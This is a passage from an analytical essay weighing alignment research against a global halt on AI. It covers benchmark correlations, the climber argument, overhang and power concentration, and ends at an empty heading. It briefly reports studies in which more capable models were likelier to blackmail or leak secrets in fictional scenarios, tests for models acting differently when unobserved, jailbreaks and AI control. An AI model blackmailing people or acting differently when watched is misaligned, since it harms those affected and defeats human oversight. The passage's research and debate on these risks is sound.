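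Their estimates of the damage were fairly close. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion more is an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that advanced AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic expected more harm, because much of the money would go to projects aiming directly at AGI. For a field of 300 alignment researchers, one to four weeks is about 6 to 23 researcher-years. But the weeks are lost at the end of the timeline, and if the field has 3,000 researchers by then, the loss is about 60 to 230 researcher-years. RLHF may have justified that loss if it is a step towards aligning superintelligence, but if it is a dead end, little offsets the loss.

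Christiano also argued that other people would have developed RLHF before long. A commenter replied that in that case his work had done no good either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, which is true of the harm as well as the benefit. His better argument is that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI and are not trying to speed it up, so any speedup they cause by accident should usually be small. RLHF may be an exception, since few safety methods have ended up in such a popular product.

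In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar overlap in safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress. They combined each chat model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score, then checked how closely these scores correlated with the models' safety results. A correlation of 1 means capability and safety rank the models in the same order, 0 means the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed.

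| What a high safety score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knows everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Is as confident as its accuracy justifies | 0.20 |
| Resists human-written jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | −0.31 |
| Does not simply agree with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

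About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the benchmarks in the first three rows are hardly distinct from capability tests. A company can raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

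This suggests that larger models will fix much of what such benchmarks measure anyway, so solving those problems early does little for safety. It doesn't prove that people who work on the benchmarks speed up AI. Flattery and dangerous knowledge, by contrast, get worse as models improve, and work on them is less likely to be capability research labeled as safety research.

Newer studies of how AI agents behave also find that safety does not simply follow from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between the two. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models did better on ordinary tasks but were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and good behaviour was −0.44 among 21 models, but weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40.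 Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar. So developers can probably make a model safer without making it more capable, although some of what they call safety research does not do this.

### False reassurance

Alignment research can also do harm by making an unsafe AI look safe. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai separates the safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand from those they cannot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI that says it wants to exterminate humanity, or that helps anyone who asks to build a biological weapon, but they may well release one whose faults are hard to see. Solving the visible problems therefore leads them to release the AI sooner, which leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may do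 more harm than good, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

He thinks MIRI should worry about this too, because its case for a halt focuses on AI takeover. If someone found a convincing solution to that problem, the public would see no reason to keep holding AI back, even though other dangers remained. Dai's follow-up list, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* (2025), includes the likelihood that AI will favour attack over defence, which would be dangerous even if every AI obeyed its owner.

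Several commenters doubted that leaders would stop for visible problems either. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". OpenAI similarly released GPT-6 Astra after outside testers could not tell whether it was safe. If leaders would release an AI regardless of visible faults, fixing one makes the released system a little safer without bringing the release forward. Dai replied to one commenter that his own argument then applies to whichever problems do delay a release. The argument remains valid with that restriction, but it covers much less research.

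The three-number model gives a rough estimate of how much reassurance is too much. In its original example, where a halt has a 5% chance, research that adds one percentage point to the chance of a good outcome without a halt is worthwhile unless it also lowers the chance of a halt by more than about two points. Failed research brings no such gain, and each point it takes off the chance of a halt lowers the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.45 points. People who are sure that alignment will fail therefore have reason to object to even slight reassurance, while people who think it might succeed can tolerate more.

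Bad tests make false reassurance more likely. AgentHarm, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, gives AI agents harmful tasks and counts failed attempts as safe, so an agent can score well by being incompetent. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable of 18 models, had the best score. On another benchmark, R-Judge, the same model labelled 96% of harmless records as unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten 5 of the 21 models on R-Judge's main measure.

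### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety work can do harm even when it does what it is meant to do. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk cannot prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so that she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

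AI safety measures might work like the chalk. By preventing early failures, they let people go on to build more powerful AI, and the failure that eventually comes is worse. The argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect the world to be.
3. AI's expected power at its first failure is higher with the safety measure than without it.
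4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

The paper suggests counting as a failure any event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. A simpler version of the argument assumes that a higher fall is always worse and that chalk always leads to one. The version above, which the paper calls non-deterministic, requires these assumptions to hold only on average, since spikes and pillows at the foot of the cliff might make a lucky high fall less damaging than an unlucky low one. It still treats failure as certain. The argument does not apply to most ordinary precautions, since sterilising surgical instruments does not lead anyone to build more dangerous ones.

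The paper considers three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and his co-authors answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that near-perfect safety takes very precise control, like hitting the centre of a dartboard, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI's ability to protect people grew as fast as its ability to harm them, chance fluctuations would put harm ahead at some point, and the result would be worse the later this happened.

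Mitigation means accepting that AI will fail and limiting the damage, as a net would for the climber. The authors argue that the same obstacles apply, and that undoing harm is harder than causing it. Anyone can make ripples by throwing a stone into a pond, but cancelling them would take extraordinary precision. Mitigation might also postpone the failure until AI is more powerful. The authors concede that some measures both prevent and soften a fall. Handles fixed to the rock would let the climber go higher, but she could also grab them on the way down, so they might be worth providing.

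Holists look beyond the first failure. Some think people would learn more from a serious accident than from a small one, or that AI's benefits before the final disaster could outweigh it. The authors answer that the climber argument applies to every later climb too, and that nobody can predict the benefits well enough to gamble on them. A third reply is harder to answer. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes his first attack larger, but you obviously should save it. The authors admit that cases like this need a more careful calculation. They add that if AI seems safe, it may attract funding that brings the disaster sooner.

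The first premise carries most of the weight. Suppose that failure is not certain, and that with safety work the climb succeeds with probability q. Let never climbing be worth 0, an early fall −d, a late fall −D and success G. If the only alternative is an early fall, safety work is worthwhile when

q > (D − d)/(G + D)

If an early fall does 1 unit of damage and a late one does 100, q has to exceed 99% when success is worth nothing, about 50% when it is worth 100, and 9% when it is worth 1,000. If q is zero, no value of success is high enough. In a footnote, the authors consider people who would accept a very low chance of success for the sake of an AI utopia, and answer that the potential damage will probably outgrow the expected benefit. This estimate of how D compares with G doesn't follow from the premises.

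Certainty of failure is also hard to defend. In replies to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne restate their reasons for doubting that alignment will work, but even the original paper's pessimist gives alignment and oversight a 10% chance each. That makes a 19% chance that at least one works if AI becomes extremely powerful. With the damage from the falls set at 1 and 100 as before, safety work is then worthwhile if success is worth more than about 420.

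Another difficulty is how to define failure. An AI accident will quite plausibly kill 10,000 people eventually, but humanity would survive that and could respond, so the size of the first failure would not settle how the future goes. If failure means extinction instead, the first one would settle it, but is no longer certain to happen. The authors themselves say that a superintelligence might ignore humans much as humans ignore ants.

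The argument also works only if an early accident would stop AI development, or at least limit how capable later systems become. AI companies kept building stronger models after the attacks of July 2026, though those attacks did far less damage than the failures the paper discusses. If the companies would also continue after a much worse accident, withholding safety work gains nothing.

People could also persuade the climber to come down, instead of giving her chalk or letting her fall. A LessWrong post about *AI Safety* objects that the analogy fits very poorly with a halt, which is now the main safety measure people argue for. *AI Safety* itself mentions a ban on certain kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of its argument. For someone who is certain that alignment will fail, the climber analogy supports a halt better than it supports leaving AI unsafe.

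### Near misses

An AI that cares about people in slightly the wrong way might be worse for them than one that is indifferent. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to keep anyone in pain. If developers want an AI to keep people alive and happy, but it learns only to keep them alive, it could preserve billions of people indefinitely, however miserable they were.

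Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, calls such outcomes near misses and warns that some could involve astronomical amounts of suffering. He compares alignment research to the Laffer curve in economics, on which raising the tax rate increases revenue up to a point and then reduces it. Harm might likewise rise as alignment improves from nothing to nearly right, and fall only when it becomes very good.

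An "s-risk" is a risk of suffering on this scale. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* distinguishes s-risks from extinction risks. A misaligned AI that filled the universe with minds in severe pain would be an s-risk even if humans survived, but one that wiped out humanity and did nothing else would not.

The theorem by Cross and colleagues allows for near misses, because the state that humans rate lowest could be far worse than extinction, but it does not show that they are likely. How much they matter depends on how probable they are and how bad they would be, and nobody knows either. Suppose alignment work converts five percentage points of extinction risk into good outcomes and another 0.1 points into near misses. If a good future is as good as extinction is bad, a near miss would have to be about 100 times as bad as extinction to cancel the benefit. Someone who thinks that preventing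 suffering matters much more than creating happiness might well accept that figure. If the work produces no good outcomes, even a tiny chance of a near miss makes it harmful. *How likely are s-risks*, a forum post asking for estimates, concedes that any numbers would be speculative. Of all the harms considered here, this one has the least evidence.

Leaving AI unaligned would not remove the risk either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* says that aligning AI with human intent seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that even accurate alignment could lock in today's values, including tolerance of suffering. People who worry most about s-risks therefore have some reason to prefer a halt, but little reason to want superintelligence built without alignment research.

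### Control for whom?

Alignment research could also do harm by giving the wrong people control. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a trade-off between the risk that a misaligned AGI takes over the world and the risk that an aligned one lets its operators do so. They doubt that anyone is fit to hold that much power.

Alignment does not inherently involve this trade-off, because developers could in principle align an AI with everyone's interests, and it would then refuse to serve one group against the rest. But the same techniques can give an AI other goals, and a small amount of further training can undo a model's safety training. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* acknowledges that its method, a variant of RLHF in which a model supplies the feedback, could make harmful systems easier to train. The number of people who could misuse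 a technique depends on the access it requires. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to jailbreak it, but changing its internal representations usually requires a developer's access, unless someone has published or stolen the weights.

Partial success in alignment could combine the dangers of success and failure. A method might give people enough control over an AI to attempt a coup or a biological attack, yet fail to stop a later system from taking over. Sparrow's objection means people must be able to overrule an AI, but whoever can overrule it can also redirect it.

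Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative. Users often get around current safeguards, but two studies cited in the paper found that access to a language model made no significant difference to plans for a biological attack. The paper also cites more recent reports from AI companies, which suggest that newer models do help with such plans. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the trade-off justifies giving up on alignment, since the reduction in takeover risk may be worth the increase in misuse. Anyone who thinks misalignment is nearly certain, and that a given method would make it less likely, should accept considerable misuse risk in exchange.

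### The least exposed work

Methods that make AI follow instructions more precisely are the most likely to cause these harms. They make products more attractive, remove faults that might have delayed a release, and give operators finer control. They may still be necessary. Dai notes Christiano's argument that researchers have to solve some visible problems, such as aligning current models, before they can solve the hidden ones. But anyone who defends such work on those grounds should be able to say which later problem it helps with.

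Work on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when somebody tries to manipulate it, looks safer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it does not lead to misuse as directly, and Ren and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks does not rise with capability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also see promise in AI control, which means monitoring and restricting AI that might be misaligned. However, they do not discuss that control lets companies use more powerful systems that they do not trust, which is the danger in the climber argument.

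Research that exposes hidden faults probably does the least harm if alignment fails. Examples include experiments that provoke misalignment in small models and tests that detect whether a system behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. This work adds little to a product, and its results can still help persuade governments to halt AI development. The main danger is that developers will treat a passed test as proof of safety. Researchers can reduce this danger by publishing what a test cannot detect and, as Ren and colleagues recommend, how closely its scores correlate with capability.

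## What could a halt cost if it fails, is badly built or never ends?

Persuading governments to halt AI development is worthwhile only if the halt leaves people better off than they would be without it. It might not if it collapses and starts a faster race, gives its enforcers frightening powers, or is never lifted.

### Overhang

An overhang is unused capacity, such as chips or methods, that builds up during a halt. Suppose governments ban the training of stronger models for three years. People keep using existing models, so chip makers still have customers and keep making better chips. Some researchers keep finding ways to train with less compute. When the ban ends, a developer can use three years of new chips and methods in one training run, and AI may improve as much within months as it otherwise would have in years.

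For this reason, an opponent of pausing in the 2023 debate expected progress to be faster and less careful after a pause was lifted. Dangerous AI would probably still arrive later than without a pause, because the overhang mostly lets developers catch up to where they would have been. But they would pass through the last few levels of capability quickly, leaving researchers less time to study each one.

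In the earlier example with five generations of models, a halt of two and a half years at the first generation raised the lessons learned from 2.5 generations' worth to 3.0, but only because later generations still took six months each. If an overhang cuts that to three months each, the total falls to about 2.2, less than with no halt. At about four months each, the total is the same as with no halt. These totals include only what researchers learn from models, so a halt could still be worthwhile if people used it to secure their data centres.

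The size of the jump depends on what continues during the halt. Let h be the factor by which the computing power that a dollar buys grows each year, and g the yearly factor by which better methods cut the compute needed. After T years, a developer with an unchanged budget can train as if it had

(hg)^T

times as much compute as before. For a three-year halt, the growth rates from the discussion of enforcement give these results:

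| What continues during the halt | h | g | Gain after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | None |
| Better chips only | 1.3 | 1 | 2.2-fold |
| Better chips, and the methods that work at any scale | 1.3 | 1.09 | 2.8-fold |
| Better chips, and methods that halve the compute needed every eight months | 1.3 | 2.8 | About 50-fold |
| Better chips, and methods that cut it six-fold a year | 1.3 | 6 | About 475-fold |

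The size of the jump depends far more on methods than on chips. It would be large only if researchers kept improving methods at nearly the old rate, although many past gains came from methods that save much compute only in very large training runs. The new methods would also have to work at full scale almost at once, without having been tested there. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a halt because fewer people would work on it, with less compute for experiments, though he adds that AI doing the research could speed it up. The table is also based on a fixed budget. The jump would be larger if companies had built many more data centres to serve customers during the halt and could switch them to training when it ended.

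Governments can prevent most of this by lifting limits in steps. In the 2023 debate, one supporter of restrictions complained that opponents were attacking a straw man, because nobody he knew wanted to stop for a while and then remove every limit. That is a good answer if the halt ends as planned, but not if it ends because a major government walks out, since the other governments would then have little reason to keep any limits.

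### When only the careful stop

A partial halt can also put developers who care less about safety in the lead. In *Against SURA* (his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), Alexander (2026) criticises the view that safety-minded AI companies should stop immediately, whether or not anyone else does. He would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades. But if the race continues, he wants the most careful companies to be in front, so that they can slow down together just before superintelligence and use their lead for alignment research. A company that stops now gives up this fallback and, in his view, does little or nothing to make a global pause more likely.

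*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) adds an economic reason. Monitoring and delay cost money, so companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, and he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he has less reason than most to want a halt. But his economic argument doesn't depend on the sponsorship or on that view. Rodriguez also notes that each week a company holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and best researchers, which would make a lost lead hard to recover.

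In Carlsmith's example of two racing countries, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country wins, 60% if the rival wins, and 10% if both show restraint. If your country would otherwise win, stopping alone lets the rival win and raises the risk by ten points. To make up for that, your decision to stop would have to raise the chance of mutual restraint by 20 points, or your safety research after stopping would have to cut the risk from the rival's system by ten points. Carlsmith notes that a developer who drops out can put more of its resources into safety research and give the results away. That might be enough if the rival wanted to use them. If the rival is just as careful as you are, stopping alone doesn't raise the risk.

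Theft could have the same effect as a partial halt. Christiano, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees a good chance that a very powerful AI would be stolen if a company held it back for safety reasons. This counts against waiting until the last moment to pause, because a pause just short of superintelligence would leave an AI far more dangerous than today's models in data centres that may not be secure.

### Who would hold the power?

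Enforcing a halt could be dangerous even if the halt works. Carlsmith's chief worry about restraining AI is that it might concentrate power. He worries much less about regulation within one country, because a regulator does not have to own what it regulates.

Hostile countries have no neutral regulator that they would all trust with their secrets. One way around this is to merge all advanced AI development into a single international project. Another is for one country to gain overwhelming military strength, perhaps by using AI, and impose the rules on everyone else. In both cases, whoever decides what others may build also controls the most powerful AI. The enforcers would need enough power to overcome the commercial and military incentives of great powers, so Carlsmith expects an unprecedented risk of abuse.

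He is especially wary of military dominance, even by democracies. He describes a strategy Amodei proposed in 2024, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its lead in AI by controlling the chip supply, use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei was not writing mainly about safety, but such a coalition could also impose a halt. Fewer secrets would leak because the coalition would not have to show its methods to adversaries, but it would hold far more power than the members of a cooperative treaty.

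*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that if safety rules reserve the most powerful AI models for a few organisations, only groups rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them will have them, and these groups could become more powerful than any state. The essay recommends open-source development instead. This is a better argument against restricting access to powerful models than against a halt, because in a full halt nobody has a stronger model to monopolise. It does apply to a halt that exempts, for example, the armed forces or a single approved laboratory.

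Unrestrained development can concentrate power too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI-enabled autocracies among the dangers of very fast AI progress. A company or government whose AI improved itself could pull far ahead of everyone else, and a ruler with enough capable machines would no longer need workers and soldiers to cooperate. For this reason, one commenter on an article about extreme power concentration says his favourite remedy is a temporary ban on superintelligence.

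Carlsmith accepts that a halt could help in this way by giving people time to build checks and balances. Even governments that doubt the danger of misalignment might join to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. He suggests making abuse less likely by dividing authority among independent bodies, requiring transparency and giving the rules an expiry date. However, a halt that has to be renewed is more likely to lapse before alignment research is ready.

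A halt that also binds its enforcers would probably spread power more evenly than a race, but one that lets them continue in secret could be worse than the race. The MIRI draft treaty does fairly well here because it covers the United States and China along with everyone else. It would still give those two governments a great deal of control over other countries' computing.

### Surveillance and war

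A halt becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Another essay in the 2023 debate, about indefinite pauses, estimated that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million at the time. The upper limit in the MIRI draft is also 10²⁴ operations. Many existing models took more compute than that, so the estimate is about what future methods might achieve. It also relies on an uncertain comparison with the human brain.

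The essay also pointed out that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Suppose an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive. If prices then kept falling at the old rate, they would return to their earlier level in about nine years. If better methods also halved the compute needed every nine months, as the essay's source found for image recognition, the two trends together would offset the increase in about two years.

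The essay concluded that keeping a pause going for more than a few decades under such conditions would probably require something close to a world government, with the power to suppress research that most countries now treat as free speech. It cited Bostrom's scenario of how a government might prevent a cheap, catastrophic technology from spreading. In that scenario, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, computers analyse the recordings, and officials send police to anyone who behaves suspiciously. The essay judged even this better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but did not consider the evidence for one strong enough in 2023.

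The opponent who warned of overhang put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if an enforced global pause happened, and the risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. On those estimates, the pause is clearly a bad idea. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, a pause with a 35% chance of tyranny would have to reduce misalignment risk by more than 35 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is possible only if the risk starts above 35%, so someone who puts it at 90% might still accept the pause.

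The 35% looks too high for a pause of a few years. One critic argued that governments and the public would almost certainly abandon the pause rather than live in a police state. If so, an attempt at a long pause is much more likely to fail than to end in tyranny. Another critic compared the warning with old fears about controlling nuclear weapons, which countries have mostly contained without creating a world dictatorship. The comparison is reassuring about inspections and treaties but less so about research, because making a nuclear weapon still takes rare material and large plants, while training a given AI takes fewer resources every year. Carlsmith likewise thinks that ruling out secret research would take much scarier surveillance than enforcing limits on compute.

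Starting a halt early might reduce how much surveillance enforcers need. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* observes that the more people allow powerful AI to spread at first, the more invasive and less effective later enforcement becomes. Anyone worried about a police state therefore has a reason to restrict compute while dangerous training still needs a huge data centre. But this advantage disappears if the halt lasts until training becomes cheap.

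Democracies could also lose ground to authoritarian governments. They might restrain their own companies while authoritarian states did not, an international halt might give those states time to catch up, or officials might share methods in order to approve new systems. A treaty could in principle preserve the democracies' lead, but Carlsmith thinks that in practice they could easily lose some or all of it through restraint. He criticises people in AI safety for dismissing this risk. Some assume that no regime could be nearly as bad as extinction. Others assume that nobody will control superintelligence, so it hardly matters who builds it first. The second assumption is reasonable for a committed pessimist, but weaker for someone who puts the risk of misalignment at 20%.

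Finally, enforcement could start a war. Sanctions, cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres all carry that risk, and Carlsmith warns that a war between great powers could endanger humanity's future, especially once they have AI-powered weapons. The essay on indefinite pauses gives the example of the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a famous pacifist during the First World War. Between 1945 and 1948, he came to believe that the West should threaten Moscow with a nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government, because he thought this was the best way to prevent nuclear annihilation. He later changed his mind, and the annihilation he expected has not happened. This doesn't prove that the danger was small, but it shows how people who are certain of disaster can come to see a reckless remedy as prudent.

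### A halt that never ends

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe because both permanently destroy most of what humanity could have become. On the impersonal view, even a very long delay loses little of the future's potential value, but a halt that never ended could lose nearly all of it. Most people alive today would die before a century-long halt ended, so for them it would be little different from a permanent one.

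The essay on indefinite pauses estimated a 10–50% chance that society will impose open-ended legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments could impose such a pause deliberately, as many have done with human cloning. They could also keep extending a temporary one. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Or governments could keep AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody builds it. The essay compared this with nuclear power in the United States, where building plants is legal but capacity has stayed roughly flat since 1990.

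Other moratoriums ended quickly, including the one biologists imposed on themselves in 1974 for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. But according to the essay, an AI pause would probably be harder to lift. If developers had to prove that a system wasn't hiding its intentions, they might not manage it for decades. An overhang would make the pause even harder to lift, because governments that foresaw a sudden jump in capability would be afraid to allow it, and the longer they waited, the larger the jump would be.

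wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk, and that now may be the best opportunity people ever get. In this account, AI progress depends on cheaper computing and rising investment, and the investment depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors, money would be hard to attract again, and AI would enter a "winter" in which only cheaper computing drove it forward.

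That would be a long delay, but it isn't a reason to expect that nobody would ever build superintelligence. Suppose investment fell to a hundredth of its present level and stayed there. If the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years, the smaller budget would buy as much computing in about 17 years as today's budget buys now. It could take longer, because lower investment might also slow the improvement of chips. But better methods would shorten the wait, and investors have returned to AI after earlier winters. If investors left, fewer chips would pile up, which would limit the overhang. Critics of a pause therefore can't expect both a prolonged collapse in investment and a huge stock of new chips when the pause ends.

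Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, takes almost the opposite view from wolajacy. She thinks stopping AI too much would do tiny harm compared with stopping it too little, and that people would be unlikely to wait an extremely long time before restarting. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters think, future people will not forget about it. She compares those who worry about this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She admits that she may be missing something, since the opposing view seems so strange to her.

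Her earlier list of technologies that people have held back gives some support to each side. The ban on human trials of strep A vaccines shows that obviously valuable research can stay halted for decades. But that ban did end, and the rewards for restarting AI would be far greater. Those rewards also make a halt hard to maintain. Carlsmith thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that people will have the option, because any real halt will be too imperfect.

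A halt could still become permanent if civilisation ended before anyone lifted it. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of civilisation ending within a thousand years is about 63%. The 2023 essay also describes a stable world government whose people come, over centuries, to see stagnation as natural, but its author did not find this particularly plausible.

How much the risk of never restarting should count depends on the danger of going ahead. As before, let a be the chance of a good outcome without a halt and A the chance after a halt that eventually ends. Let n be the chance that the halt never ends, and w the value of a world that never builds superintelligence, on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and a good future with superintelligence is 1. The halt is worthwhile when

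(1 − n)A + nw > a

On the harshest assumption, that a world without superintelligence is worth nothing, the largest acceptable n is:

| Good outcome without a halt (a) | Good outcome after a halt that ends (A) | Halt if the chance that it never ends is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 70% | 29% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% |
| 98% | 99% | 1% |

Unlike people who think AI will probably go well, those who think friendly AI is unlikely under present conditions can therefore accept a large chance that a halt never ends, as long as they expect the extra time to help. This explains part of the disagreement between Grace and wolajacy, who writes of a "moderate" risk, though they also disagree about n.

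The best-known supporters of a halt do not want it to be permanent. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They reject the choice between building superintelligence now and never having it, and want people to take the time to do it properly. *The Problem* likewise argues against building superintelligence at least until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

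### Could narrower AI be enough?

People would lose much less from a permanent halt if weaker or more specialised AI could provide most of what they want from superintelligence. Rodriguez thinks existing models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. Carlsmith describes a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, to develop "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. A tool might be brilliant at designing drugs but unable to do anything else, or it might answer questions on every subject without acting by itself.

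In the formula above, tool AI raises w. In the third row of the table, AI has an 80% chance of going well without a halt and a 90% chance with one. If a world with only tool AI is worth half as much as a good future with superintelligence, the largest acceptable chance that the halt never ends rises from 11% to 25%. If that world is worth more than 80% as much, a halt is better than going ahead even if it is certain to be permanent.

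Carlsmith agrees that there may be many useful designs of this kind, but he suspects that people would lose more by giving up the dangerous ones than Aguirre hopes. Much of the commercial value of recent AI comes from agents that carry out long projects without supervision, and the proposal would restrict that sort of autonomy. The restriction would also be hard to enforce, because a programmer can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by writing ordinary software that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries that step out. A ban on autonomy would therefore have to cover how people use models as well as how developers train them.

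Carlsmith treats tool AI as a temporary stage because permanent restrictions would need permanent enforcement, with all its dangers, and because losing superintelligence's main benefits forever could be catastrophic. That judgement is much more persuasive to someone who takes the impersonal view than to someone who mainly wants cures for today's diseases, since narrower systems might help find many of those cures.

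### If friendly AI is impossible

For someone who believes that friendly AI is impossible, a and A are both zero, so any w above zero makes a permanent halt better than going ahead. If that belief is right, humanity would lose no achievable benefit by giving up superintelligence. Bostrom's objection to stagnation applies only if superintelligence could have gone well, or if the ban also blocked other progress, such as settling space with weaker machines.

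A related argument for a halt does not depend on a proof of impossibility. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz discusses "handoverism", or planning to let AIs take charge of the world. He finds that the alternatives people propose are either worse or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows that avoids a handover and isn't at least as doomed is not to build superintelligence. He is judging existing plans, and he says it would be really good if somebody found a better one. His argument therefore supports a halt until somebody does, whereas a proof of impossibility would support a permanent ban.

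Even people who think alignment is impossible have to worry about how long a ban would last. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would last a century on average. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly chance of collapse would have to be below 0.07%, and no arms treaty has a record close to that reliable. These people should probably value a ban for the years it adds, and prefer one that the public could tolerate for a long time to a harsher one that it would soon overthrow. They have as much reason as anyone to worry about tyranny, but less reason to worry about an overhang, because they think superintelligence would end in disaster however slowly people approached it.

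The pessimists could also be wrong. Someone who is 90% sure that friendly AI is impossible still gives it a 10% chance, and on the impersonal view that chance may be worth far more than everything a world without superintelligence could offer. A ban that later generations can repeal protects them if the pessimists are right, and gives up much less than a permanent ban if the pessimists are wrong. But later generations could also repeal it too soon.

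## How should people and organisations divide their effort?

A researcher choosing a job or a donor choosing a grant adds a little to what everyone else is already doing, and no one can choose between a halt and friendly AI for the whole world. So the best choice depends on where other people's money and time are going, as well as on which strategy is better. MIRI and Anthropic have both said what they would do if alignment research was not going to succeed, and they set very different standards for giving up on it.

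### MIRI changes course

MIRI worked on friendly AI for about two decades. In 2017 it began an engineering-heavy research programme, but by December 2020 Soares had concluded that the programme had "largely failed". MIRI then scaled back its alignment research and spent two years looking for a better plan. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it would put policy and communications first. He thought the whole field, including MIRI, was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

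Pessimism about research was only part of the reason, since MIRI had been pessimistic for years and had still thought technical work more promising than an international agreement. Two things changed in 2023. Some of the staff found GPT-4 and its predecessor more impressive than they had expected, which suggested that less time was left. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide moratorium was the most-read page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday.

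Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. This compares the plans' overall chances, which are a poor guide to where extra effort helps most. The warm reception in 2023 was a better argument for policy work, because it suggested that a small organisation could change what politicians thought. If governments would not accept a moratorium, MIRI's fallback was for them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to impose a moratorium later.

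At least one MIRI staff member disagreed with the new priorities. In a footnote to the announcement, this person argued that MIRI was best at research, and should aim it at safety standards and at persuading government advisers and company leaders.

MIRI kept a small amount of in-house alignment research, although Bourgon had become more doubtful that such work could produce results in time unless a policy change gave researchers longer.

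MIRI's main product since then has been Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI also drafted its treaty, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and helped draft the European Union's code of practice for AI. MIRI's *Announcing* (June 2026) introduced a daily news service called AI StopWatch and reported an opinion piece in *The Hill* calling for the United States to lead a global halt. Soares still gives many interviews. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* describes one in which he put the chance of extinction within ten years above 50% and asked governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI, while allowing narrower systems for purposes such as cancer research.

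It is hard to tell how much this has achieved. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but they may have said so out of politeness. Public concern rose sharply in September 2026, and MIRI links this to a resignation at Anthropic, calls for a slowdown from inside the industry, and a series of rogue AI incidents. MIRI organised none of these, though its book may have influenced some of the people involved.

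### Anthropic's plan for the pessimistic case

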